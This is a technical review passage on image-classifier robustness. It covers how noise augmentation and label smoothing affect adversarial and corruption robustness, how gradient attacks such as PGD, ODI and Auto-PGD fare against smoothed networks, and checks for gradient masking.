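$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j\, \|\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_j\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2 z_k)$$

The first sum is never negative because it consists of squared differences between logit gradients. The gradient gap is the L1 norm of these same differences. The second sum contains the curvature of the logits, multiplied by the network's error on the label.

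Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why the second sum can be dropped. A sufficiently flexible network minimises the noise-free loss by outputting the average label for each input, even if individual labels differ from that average. Weak noise shifts this solution only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so near the minimum the second sum adds only about $\sigma^4$ to the loss, no more than the terms already left out of the expansion. Bishop derived this for squared error and for cross-entropy with a separate sigmoid for each class, and the formula above is the softmax counterpart. For squared error, the penalty is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the sum of the squared input gradients of all outputs, which for a linear model is again the ridge penalty.

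Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the result to networks with noise in every layer. Each layer adds a penalty of the form $\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(J_k^\top H_L J_k)$, where $J_k$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer and $H_L$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. Layer 0 is the image itself, so its term is the penalty from noise augmentation. For classification, they write the penalty with only the diagonal of $H_L$. Without the cross terms, the formula would penalise a gradient shared by all the logits, even though such a gradient doesn't change the probabilities or the prediction.

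With two classes and a gradient $g$ of the logit gap, the penalty is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \|g\|_2^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. Training can therefore lower the penalty by flattening the network's logits or by making the network more confident. Scaling up the logits makes the network more confident without moving the boundary.

### Where the approximation fails

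The formula quickly becomes inaccurate as $\sigma$ grows. In a hypothetical case with two classes, a logit gap of 12 and a flat boundary at an L2 distance of 0.25, $\|g\|_2 = 48$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula gives an average loss of 0.0000069, which is correct to within 1%. At $\sigma = 0.1$, it gives 0.00008, but the true average is about 0.017, more than 200 times as large. Nearly all of that loss comes from the rare noisy copies that land near or beyond the boundary. The formula doesn't account for them because it expands the loss around the clean image, where the loss is almost flat.

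The formula also gets the effect of larger logits wrong. Doubling all the logits in this example raises the average loss to about 0.022, whereas the formula predicts a fall almost to zero. The loss rises because the noisy copies that cross the boundary are now misclassified by twice the margin. Strong noise therefore prevents the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits.

Camuto and colleagues did find that the penalty outweighed the remaining terms for noise variances from 0.1 to 4. They checked this at initialisation and during the first 100 training steps, when a network's predictions are all still uncertain and the problem in the example cannot arise. In a more informative test, they trained small networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, once with noise of variance 0.1 and once with the penalty instead. The test loss was nearly the same throughout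 both runs.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, got a different result with a larger network on CIFAR-10. They tuned the strengths of a gradient penalty and noise augmentation separately, then tested both on corrupted images. The gradient penalty had only a limited effect and could not account for the gains from noise. The two groups measured different outcomes, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the formula is safest to use for weak noise, and most robustness experiments use stronger noise.

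### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

For stronger noise, geometry is more useful than calculus. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an L2 distance $d$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies is therefore

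$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked through the case of CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary lies at a distance of only 0.23. A typical noisy copy lies much farther out, at $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. So a network can withstand 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still have an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

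The usual L-infinity budget extends well past that distance. A corner of the box, where every pixel value changes by 8/255, is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$ from the clean image. This is 17 times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction, and the chance that a random draw gets that far towards a given corner is less than one in $10^{67}$. The ratio is about the same on MNIST, where the noise is much stronger but the corner is also farther away, at a distance of 8.4 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.3.

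An attacker can move the image the full 1.74 towards the boundary only if every pixel matters equally. If the entries of $g$ vary like draws from a normal distribution, the best signed step still moves it about 1.4. To be safe from that step, the image would have to be more than 1.4 from a flat boundary, and at that distance fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{43}$ would cross it.

No training run could enforce such a rate. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes over 50,000 images, or 10 million noisy copies. If every image had one flat boundary at a distance of 0.52 and $\sigma$ were 0.1, about one of those copies would land on the wrong side. Cross-entropy also penalizes copies that land on the correct side but close to the boundary. Those become rare too, so the pressure to push the boundary outwards fades long before its distance reaches 1.4.

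Stronger noise would push the decision boundary farther from the training images, but networks have trouble learning from it. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks at the same noise level, test accuracy was 90.4% at $\sigma = 0.075$, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. Training accuracy stayed above 99% at all three levels, so the networks fitted the noisy training images but did not generalize well to new noisy images.

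The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality partly rules out avoiding this problem with a boundary of another shape. For any classifier that errs on a share $\mu < \frac{1}{2}$ of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, and only a flat boundary achieves this maximum. However, the inequality concerns the noisy copies, and attackers usually start from the clean image. It also gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a very low error rate in noise is no guarantee against attack. A thin spike of misclassified images could reach almost to the clean image and take up so little volume that random noise would practically never hit it.

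### Are real boundaries flat enough?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier on images with $N$ pixel values, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the prediction. For CIFAR-10, that factor is 55. If an attacker can freely combine $m$ random directions, the factor falls to $\sqrt{N/m}$, so when $m$ is 1% of $N$, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one. The same relations hold for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary curves little enough over these distances.

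To check this, they took 1,000 images for each of four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and divided the measured ratio by the predicted one. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. Plots of two-dimensional slices showed nearly straight boundaries except where three classes meet. The test did not cover single random directions, where the theory allows much more scatter. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise and again found that the bounds predicted the behaviour of deep networks well.

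Ford and colleagues examined what training on noise changes, which the experiments above did not. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$, and the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues. For most images, the noise level and the distance to the nearest error were close to the linear relationship that a flat decision boundary predicts. Both kinds of training increased both measures on average, but noise augmentation increased the tolerable noise level more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the linear relationship, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. PGD can miss the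 nearest error, so all these distances may be overestimates.

One of their ImageNet examples shows that a single kind of error can give a misleading estimate of the distance to the nearest error. For a picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.246 if the boundary is flat. PGD targeting that class found an error at 0.189. When any wrong class was allowed, PGD found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance estimated from the poodle errors.

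### Tests of noise augmentation as a defence

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed noise augmentation as a defence in its own right. They trained a small convolutional network on ten noisy copies of each training image, with $\sigma = 0.3$ on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They argued that adversarial training makes a network robust in only a few directions per image, whereas noise covers many and also makes the network's confidence fall gradually as inputs move away from the data.

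In their white-box test, they increased an FGSM perturbation in small steps until the prediction changed. The average perturbation needed, relative to the length of the image vector, rose from 0.202 to 0.440. They also attacked the network with examples computed on another network:

| Transfer attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 94.5% | 98.5% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
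| Random step, then FGSM | 40.7% | 80.3% | 57.2% | 71.9% |
| DeepFool | 93.0% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 93.1% | 97.9% | 77.8% | 76.6% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both search for the smallest change that fools the source network. On CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against both, so it improved only against the FGSM variants. None of the white-box tests used PGD or an attack on the logits. When a defence is tested this way, much of its apparent robustness could be due to the weakness of the attack. The MNIST budget of 0.1 is also only a third of the usual one.

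Zantedeschi and colleagues also measured the average L2 norm of the loss gradient on MNIST, which was 0.061 for the ordinary network, 0.024 with noise and 0.229 with label smoothing. They took this as evidence that noise makes a network smoother and label smoothing makes it less smooth. But the gradient of cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence as well as its slope. With two classes, its size is $(1-p_y)\|g\|_2$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class and $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. It therefore shrinks when the network becomes more confident and grows when label smoothing makes it less confident, even if the decision boundary does not move. The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap would have been a better measure. Using that ratio, Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing helped on MNIST only in combination with noise.

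Ford and colleagues ran a stronger white-box test, with 100 steps of PGD. Noise augmentation improved robustness to small perturbations, but less than adversarial training did. They describe the gain as moderate and present it as evidence of a link between the two kinds of error, without recommending noise as a defence. A moderate gain is about what one would expect, because the boundary moves out only as far as the noisy images still reach it.

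Kindermans and Staats (2022, *When adversarial examples are excusable*) report a much larger effect. They built an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes, and approximated training on unlimited data. They still found adversarial examples almost everywhere, often as obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that could occur in the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary, where people would also hesitate.

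A small calculation helps to reconcile this with the results on CIFAR-10. Suppose the training set consists of just two images, $a$ and $b$, from different classes and a distance $r$ apart. The classifier that minimises the average loss over their noisy copies has the logit gap

$$\frac{\|x-b\|_2^2 - \|x-a\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is zero exactly halfway between them. The perfect solution is therefore as robust as anyone could ask. But for $r = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the halfway point is 50 standard deviations from either image. No noisy copy ever comes near it, so a real network can run its boundary much closer to $a$ or $b$ at no measurable cost. The example also shows how little weak noise restrains the logits. The ideal gap at $a$ is 5,000, compared with 4.5 for label smoothing with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. With unlimited data, training images fill in much of the space that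 noise alone leaves untested. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the gap between training and test accuracy in noise suggests that this is too few.

### Accuracy on noisy and corrupted images

Noise augmentation protects networks much better against image changes that aren't designed to fool them than against adversarial attacks. Researchers test this with "common corruptions" such as noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and compression, applied at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and MNIST-C are the corrupted versions of the standard test sets.

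Ford and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10-C. The noise-trained one used $\sigma$ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
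| Low contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |

The overall gain of five points includes a rise of over 30 points on shot noise and a fall of the same size on low contrast. The fall may have occurred because a network trained on noise learns to ignore small differences between pixels, and low contrast makes all differences small. Raising the upper limit of $\sigma$ to 0.4 lowered the overall figure to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

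The results of training with noise depend a good deal on how it is done. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tuned $\sigma$, added noise to only half of the images in each batch, and started from a trained ImageNet network instead of training from scratch. With these choices, noise training beat almost all earlier defences on ImageNet-C, whereas previous attempts with noise had given mixed results.

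Kireev and colleagues found why mixing in clean images helps. In a space with thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always has nearly the same length. At $\sigma = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10, nearly every noisy copy lies between 2.6 and 2.9 from the clean image. Training on noisy copies alone therefore covers only a thin shell around each clean image and guarantees nothing about how the network behaves inside it. They found that the loss of such a network was lowest just below $\sigma = 0.05$ and higher on cleaner images. Adding noise to only half of each batch reduced this overfitting to one noise level and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training.

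The shell also matters for adversarial robustness because every image within the 8/255 budget lies inside it, at most 1.74 from the original. Training on noise of this one strength never places a copy in that region. Including clean images in the batch adds only a point at the centre, which leaves the space between the centre and the shell, where the attacker works, without training examples.

Ford and colleagues define both properties in terms of $E$, the set of images that the network gets wrong. Robustness to a corruption is the probability that a randomly corrupted image lies outside $E$. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image has no point of $E$ within the perturbation budget. The first depends on how much of the corrupted distribution $E$ covers, and the second on how close the nearest point of $E$ is to the clean image. Training can therefore make $E$ much smaller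 without moving that nearest point much farther away.

Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a tiny budget of 1/255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 82.7%, but with the standard budget of 8/255 accuracy was only 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. The standard budget for resisting attacks is therefore a poor choice for corruptions. This may also explain part of a disagreement in the literature. Ford and colleagues expected robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions to improve together, while Rusak and colleagues saw severe losses on several corruptions when they tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Their own noise-trained network was much more accurate than an ordinary one on corrupted images but only slightly more accurate under attack.

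Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, and trained the classifier against it. This brought the training closer to defending against an attacker and further improved accuracy on corrupted images. But the generator controlled only the distribution from which it drew each pixel's noise, independently of the other pixels. It could not tailor the noise to a particular image by brightening some pixels and darkening others, as FGSM and PGD do.

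Accuracy in noise can still help to expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences whose apparent robustness Athalye and colleagues had already traced to masked gradients, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But an effective defence can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists L-infinity attacks well, yet in noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes to every pixel but not the occasional large ones that Gaussian noise contains.

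## Why gradient attacks fail on label-smoothed classifiers, and which attacks succeed

Label smoothing often improves accuracy under PGD much more than noise augmentation does, but almost all of that gain disappears under better attacks. At a budget of 8/255, one label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network had 75% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 0.15% against an attack that chose its starting points more carefully. PGD had missed adversarial examples that the other attack found. Several groups have tried to explain why, with partial success.

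### Robust accuracy under stronger attacks

Summers and Dinneen attacked an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, just under the usual 8/255. They kept PGD's step size at about a quarter of the budget and increased the number of steps. They also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on a sample of 1,000 images because the whole test set would have taken about 90 hours.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
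|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 8.9% | 45.4% |

The label-smoothed network appears more robust than the adversarially trained one under FGSM. But when an iterative attack is extended from 20 to 1,000 steps, the smoothed network's accuracy falls by 27 points, while the adversarially trained network's falls by 0.1. The difference between 7.2% and 8.9% accuracy under the two attacks could easily be sampling error. The two attacks may also fail on different images, in which case fewer than 7% would be classified correctly under both.

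The apparent robustness was much more fragile on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 11.5% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. On SVHN, with a larger budget of 12/255, accuracy was 50.8% under FGSM and 1.3% under 20 steps of PGD. A 20-step attack was therefore enough to show that the smoothed networks were not robust on two of the three datasets, which testing on CIFAR-10 alone would have missed.

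Fu and colleagues used a larger network, a WideResNet with 34 layers. They first trained a series of these at different smoothing strengths and attacked each with 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy became substantial once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, so they used 0.9 for the remaining tests:

| Attack | Steps and step size | Restarts | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
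| FGSM | 1 | none | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD | 10 of $\varepsilon/5$ | none | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD | 20 of $\varepsilon/10$ | none | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD | 40 of $\varepsilon/20$ | none | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| PGD on the margin | 20 of $\varepsilon/10$ | none | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| Multi-targeted | 20 of $\varepsilon/10$ | 18 | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 100, automatic | 1 | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Output-diversified initialization | 20 of $\varepsilon/10$ | 20 | 0.15% | 49.1% |

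The multi-targeted attack picks one rival class at each restart and tries to close the gap to that class only. Output-diversified initialization (ODI) first moves the image so that its logits change in a randomly chosen direction, then runs PGD on the margin from there. Auto-PGD is the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack, which Fu and colleagues label "AA". Across all these attacks, accuracy varies by at most eight points for the adversarially trained network and by almost 75 for the smoothed network.

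Single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD with 20 or 40 steps, although an iterated attack should be at least as strong. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as a symptom of masked gradients. Summers and Dinneen didn't see it, since PGD was stronger than FGSM from five steps on in their results, so the absence of a reversal doesn't guarantee that gradients aren't masked.

Accuracy also rose from 64.0% to 74.8% when Fu and colleagues increased the attack from 10 steps to 20. They took this as a sign that the robustness is unstable, but they had also halved the step size, so each attack could travel at most twice the budget in total. Summers and Dinneen's 1,000 steps of constant size could cover 260 times the budget. The two results are compatible if extra steps help mainly by letting the attack travel farther, and if dividing the same distance into smaller steps can make the attack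 more likely to get stuck.

Full AutoAttack includes the Auto-PGD attack that left 6.9% accuracy, so it would have left at most 6.9%. Results for full AutoAttack on networks trained with label smoothing alone are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, gives an idea of what to expect. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models that lacked adversarial robustness to less than 10% accuracy. These scores were too low to compare usefully, so the study relied on a milder test.

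### The early favourable results

Goibert and Dohmatob reached a much more positive conclusion in 2019. They reported that label smoothing always made networks more robust than ordinary training did and that it could compete with adversarial training. Their main iterated attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the clean image. The results for standard label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.005$, which takes just half a percent of the weight from the correct class, show what is wrong:

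| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.0% | 81.5% | 49.8% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 11.7% | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| SVHN, 0.2 | 0.0% | 36.2% | 1.4% |

Doubling the attack budget on MNIST lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 0.2 points, and quadrupling it on SVHN lowered accuracy by 0.9. Yet a budget of 0.4 on MNIST is close to the 0.5 at which an attacker can turn every image grey. The larger budgets made the same attack more effective against the other two networks, so it probably got stuck on the smoothed one. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced the accuracy of MNIST networks with stronger smoothing to zero at a budget of only 0.3.

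The comparison with adversarial training is also weaker than it looks. Goibert and Dohmatob trained their baseline against only three-step PGD, and on SVHN they used a perturbation budget of 0.05, so its collapse at 0.2 is unsurprising.

Their other two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and have no preset budget. An image survives only if the search fails, and it may still have an adversarial example nearby. Even so, under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the MNIST network with standard smoothing had at most 5.8% accuracy, against 44.2% for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed residual networks kept up to about 23%, but according to a footnote, the attack ran for too few iterations there and more would have broken the models. Smoothing did not always help; under DeepFool on SVHN, accuracy was 3.1% for the ordinary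 network and 0.7% with standard smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Summers and Dinneen report that Kurakin and colleagues had found the opposite effect on ImageNet, where a slight amount of label smoothing reduced robustness by about 1%. This doesn't conflict with the high PGD figures on CIFAR-10, since those mostly come from far stronger smoothing, but it is another reason not to treat improved robustness as a general property of smoothed labels. Even the apparent robustness varies between studies on the same dataset. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, Fu and colleagues measured 34.2%, while Summers and Dinneen measured 0.2% with a smaller network.

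### Dependence on the starting point and step size

In Fu and colleagues' tests, the outcome depended strongly on where the attack began. ODI and PGD on the margin used the same loss, number of steps and step size, and differed only in their starting points and number of restarts. The smoothed network's accuracy was 74.1% under PGD and 0.15% under ODI, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy differed by less than two points. The restarts probably don't explain the whole drop, because the multi-targeted attack used almost as many, from random starting points, and left the smoothed network at 25.0%.

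A second test used Carlini and Wagner's original L2 attack. Accuracy fell to 8.5% when the search began at a black image, far outside the budget, but was 37.8% when it began at the image under attack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 42.1% and 43.1% from the same two starting points.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be how the Carlini–Wagner attack was tuned. The attack minimises the distance from the original image plus a constant $c$ times the margin, and $c$ is normally tuned for each image. Fu and colleagues fixed it at 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the logits have about one twenty-fifth of their ordinary range, so the margin has much less weight relative to the distance, and a search that starts at the original image gains little by moving away from it. Repeating the attack with a larger $c$ would test this.

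Fu and colleagues also designed an attack of their own. They wrote each pixel as a smooth function of an unbounded variable,

$$x_i = x_i^{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_i^{\max} - x_i^{\min})(\tanh w_i + 1)$$

where $x_i^{\min}$ and $x_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values that the budget and the pixel range allow. The search can then move $w$ freely without ever leaving the budget, so it needs no projection. It follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Larger steps worked much better against the smoothed network, and its accuracy was still falling as the number of steps approached 500. The adversarially trained networks barely responded to the step size, and the attack on them converged sooner.

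From these results, Fu and colleagues conclude that the starting point matters most, followed by the step size and then the loss function. The comparison with ODI supports ranking the starting point first. The order of the other two is less certain, because the multi-targeted attack and Auto-PGD each differ from plain PGD in several ways.

Fu and colleagues' one-dimensional picture suggests a possible explanation for these findings. PGD follows the correct logit downhill to one side of the image. If smoothing has spread the boundary points apart, there may be none within the budget on that side, though there may be one on the other. A new starting point or a long step gives PGD another chance to find it. However, Fu and colleagues did not check whether real networks have this shape, and they write that they have not found out why smoothing has this effect.

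### Imbalanced gradients

A more specific explanation comes from Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*. An attack on the margin follows a gradient with two parts, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest rival logit:

$$\nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x (-z_y)$$

Raising a rival class's logit and lowering the correct class's logit can require opposite changes to the same pixel. If one part of the gradient is much larger, it determines the direction of the change, even when following the other part would have led to an adversarial example.

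Suppose an image has one dimension. Moving right lowers the correct logit by 3 per unit and the rival logit by 1. The gap shrinks by 2 per unit, so an attack that follows the gradient moves right. If the correct logit then levels off while it is still above the rival, the attack fails. To the left, the correct logit rises at first but soon levels off, while the rival keeps rising and overtakes it. The attack never goes that way because the gap widens before it closes.

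Ma and colleagues measure this in a network using only the pixels where the two parts disagree. They add up the size of the combined gradient separately over the pixels where $z_{\max}$ dominates and those where $-z_y$ dominates, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means balance. Training with a smoothing strength of 0.5 raised the ratio, most sharply in a network without adversarial training.

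Their Margin Decomposition attack deals with the imbalance by treating the parts separately. It spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on just one part, alternating between the two from restart to restart, and the remaining 80 on the whole margin. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained on clean images, the results at 8/255 were:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
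| Ordinary | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing | 48.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% |

The last column doesn't prove that imbalance caused PGD to fail. The new attack also begins with steps of twice the budget, 20 times as long as PGD's, and Fu and colleagues found that long steps work.

An experiment that varied only the loss, keeping the step size and number of steps fixed, gives better evidence for the explanation. Attacking $z_{\max}$ alone succeeded more often than attacking the whole margin on four defences with high imbalance ratios, but less often on a standard adversarially trained network with a low ratio. For one of the four defences, Ma and colleagues also plotted the margin loss along the direction that lowers $z_y$. The loss was flat in that direction and rose steeply in the opposite one, so the attack could succeed by increasing the correct logit. Three of the four defences used softened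 labels, but all four used adversarial training, so the experiment supports the mechanism without testing it on smoothing alone.

Why should smoothing create an imbalance? Ma and colleagues suspect that it shrinks the gradients of the rival logits by pushing those logits toward equality. This is a conjecture, but some algebra makes it plausible. The gradient of cross-entropy, which the attacker computes with the original one-hot label, is

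$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

If the network's output matches the smoothed label, the rival logits stay equal near the image, and all the logits sum to a constant, then with ten classes each rival's gradient is $-\frac{1}{9}\nabla_x z_y$. The expression above reduces to $-\alpha \nabla_x z_y$, and the gradient of the margin to $-\frac{10}{9}\nabla_x z_y$. These two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, so PGD takes the same step with either loss, and that step contains no information about which rival logit is easiest to raise.

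This idealised case fits two observations. Fu and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with cross-entropy (74.8%) and with the margin (74.1%). Ma and colleagues found that, on imbalanced networks, attacking cross-entropy was about as effective as attacking $-z_y$ alone. In a real network the rivals differ a little, especially away from the training images. An attacker has to exploit those differences, for example by aiming at one rival at a time or starting from an image with more varied logits.

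Fu and colleagues object that the imbalance explanation is too absolute and leaves open how smoothing produces the imbalance. Ma and colleagues warn that the ratio doesn't predict how far PGD will overestimate robustness. They found that one defence had a higher ratio than two others but was much more robust than either. The ratio also describes only the point at which they measured it, and can change during an attack.

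### Why this differs from defensive distillation

PGD fails on a smoothed network for a different reason than older attacks fail on a defensively distilled one, though both defenses use soft labels. In a distilled network, the softmax saturates, so the factor $1 - p_y$ in the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero.

Label smoothing has the opposite effect on the factor $1 - p_y$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the preferred output gives the correct class a probability of 0.19, so the factor is 0.81. The gradient may still be small because the logits are small, but FGSM and PGD use only its sign, so its size doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero.

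Defensive distillation leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, so attacking the logits directly was enough to break it. Label smoothing leaves a gradient that misdirects the attack, so replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss lowered the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' smoothed network by less than a percentage point.

### Curvature and smooth loss surfaces

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, study the problem through the curvature of the loss. If $g$ is the gradient at an image and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, a step $\delta$ changes the gradient to about $g + H\delta$. When the curvature is high, many entries can change sign before the step is complete, so the direction the attacker chose no longer matches the gradient. Lee and colleagues assume that robust networks have low curvature and use this to measure both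 robustness and the strength of adversarial examples. They combine this measure with a check that uses black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients. Some defences whose scores depended on masking performed up to 32% worse than earlier measures had suggested.

Their study combines smoothing with Gaussian noise, so it is only indirect evidence about smoothing alone. Low curvature makes the result of a gradient attack more trustworthy, but it does not guarantee that the network is hard to fool. A linear classifier has no curvature in its logits, yet Goodfellow and colleagues used one to explain why adversarial examples exist.

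In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue instead that smoothed labels weaken the gradients that update the network during training, so it learns a loss surface that is smooth only near the training images. Near those images, the attacker's gradients are weak, but adversarial examples remain a little farther out.

The first step of this argument doesn't hold in general. For the correct class, the training gradient with respect to the logit is $p_y - 1$ with an ordinary label, and $p_y - 0.9$ if smoothing lowers the label's value to 0.9. Smoothing makes the gradient smaller at $p_y = 0.5$, but at $p_y = 0.999$ it increases the gradient's size from 0.001 to 0.099, about a hundredfold. The conclusion might still be right, since a surface that is flat near the image and steep farther away would produce many of the failures above, but the argument doesn't establish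 it.

None of these accounts explains why so little smoothing makes a one-step attack much less effective. When Summers and Dinneen moved 1% of the label's weight to the wrong classes, accuracy under FGSM rose from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as smoothing increased. They called the FGSM result remarkable but did not explain it.

### Checks for gradient masking

An evaluator can detect masking without knowing its cause. In a widely used 2019 checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to adapt attacks to the defence, use a diverse set of attacks, and show that each attack has converged. Each check addresses a different way an attack can fail, so passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

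Adding steps of the same size tests whether the attack stopped too early. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 network failed this test, with accuracy falling from 34.4% to 7.2%. Fu and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 40 steps, but this is a poor version of the test because they also shrank the step size. A stable result rules out only premature stopping, since an attack can get stuck where more steps don't help. Naseer and colleagues deliberately built such a case by combining smoothing with training on one-step adversarial examples. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 74.5% after 20 steps of PGD and 72.9% after 100, which looks like convergence. An attack that took its direction partly from a second network without masked gradients reduced accuracy to 29.7%.

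If restarting an attack from many points doesn't change the accuracy, an unlucky start is unlikely to be why the attack failed, provided the points differ enough. Ma and colleagues' PGD attack used five random restarts and still left the smoothed network with 10.9% accuracy, all of it spurious. ODI used 20 starting points, chosen to vary the logits, and reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network to almost zero.

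Using the margin instead of cross-entropy as the attack's loss rules out a saturated softmax as the reason an attack fails. Fu and colleagues' network withstood a margin attack but was still not robust. Targeting individual wrong classes is a stronger test, and it reduced the same network's accuracy to 25.0%. Two of the four attacks in the standard version of AutoAttack do this. One of them uses the difference of logits ratio loss, which divides the margin by the spread among the largest logits, so shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the loss.

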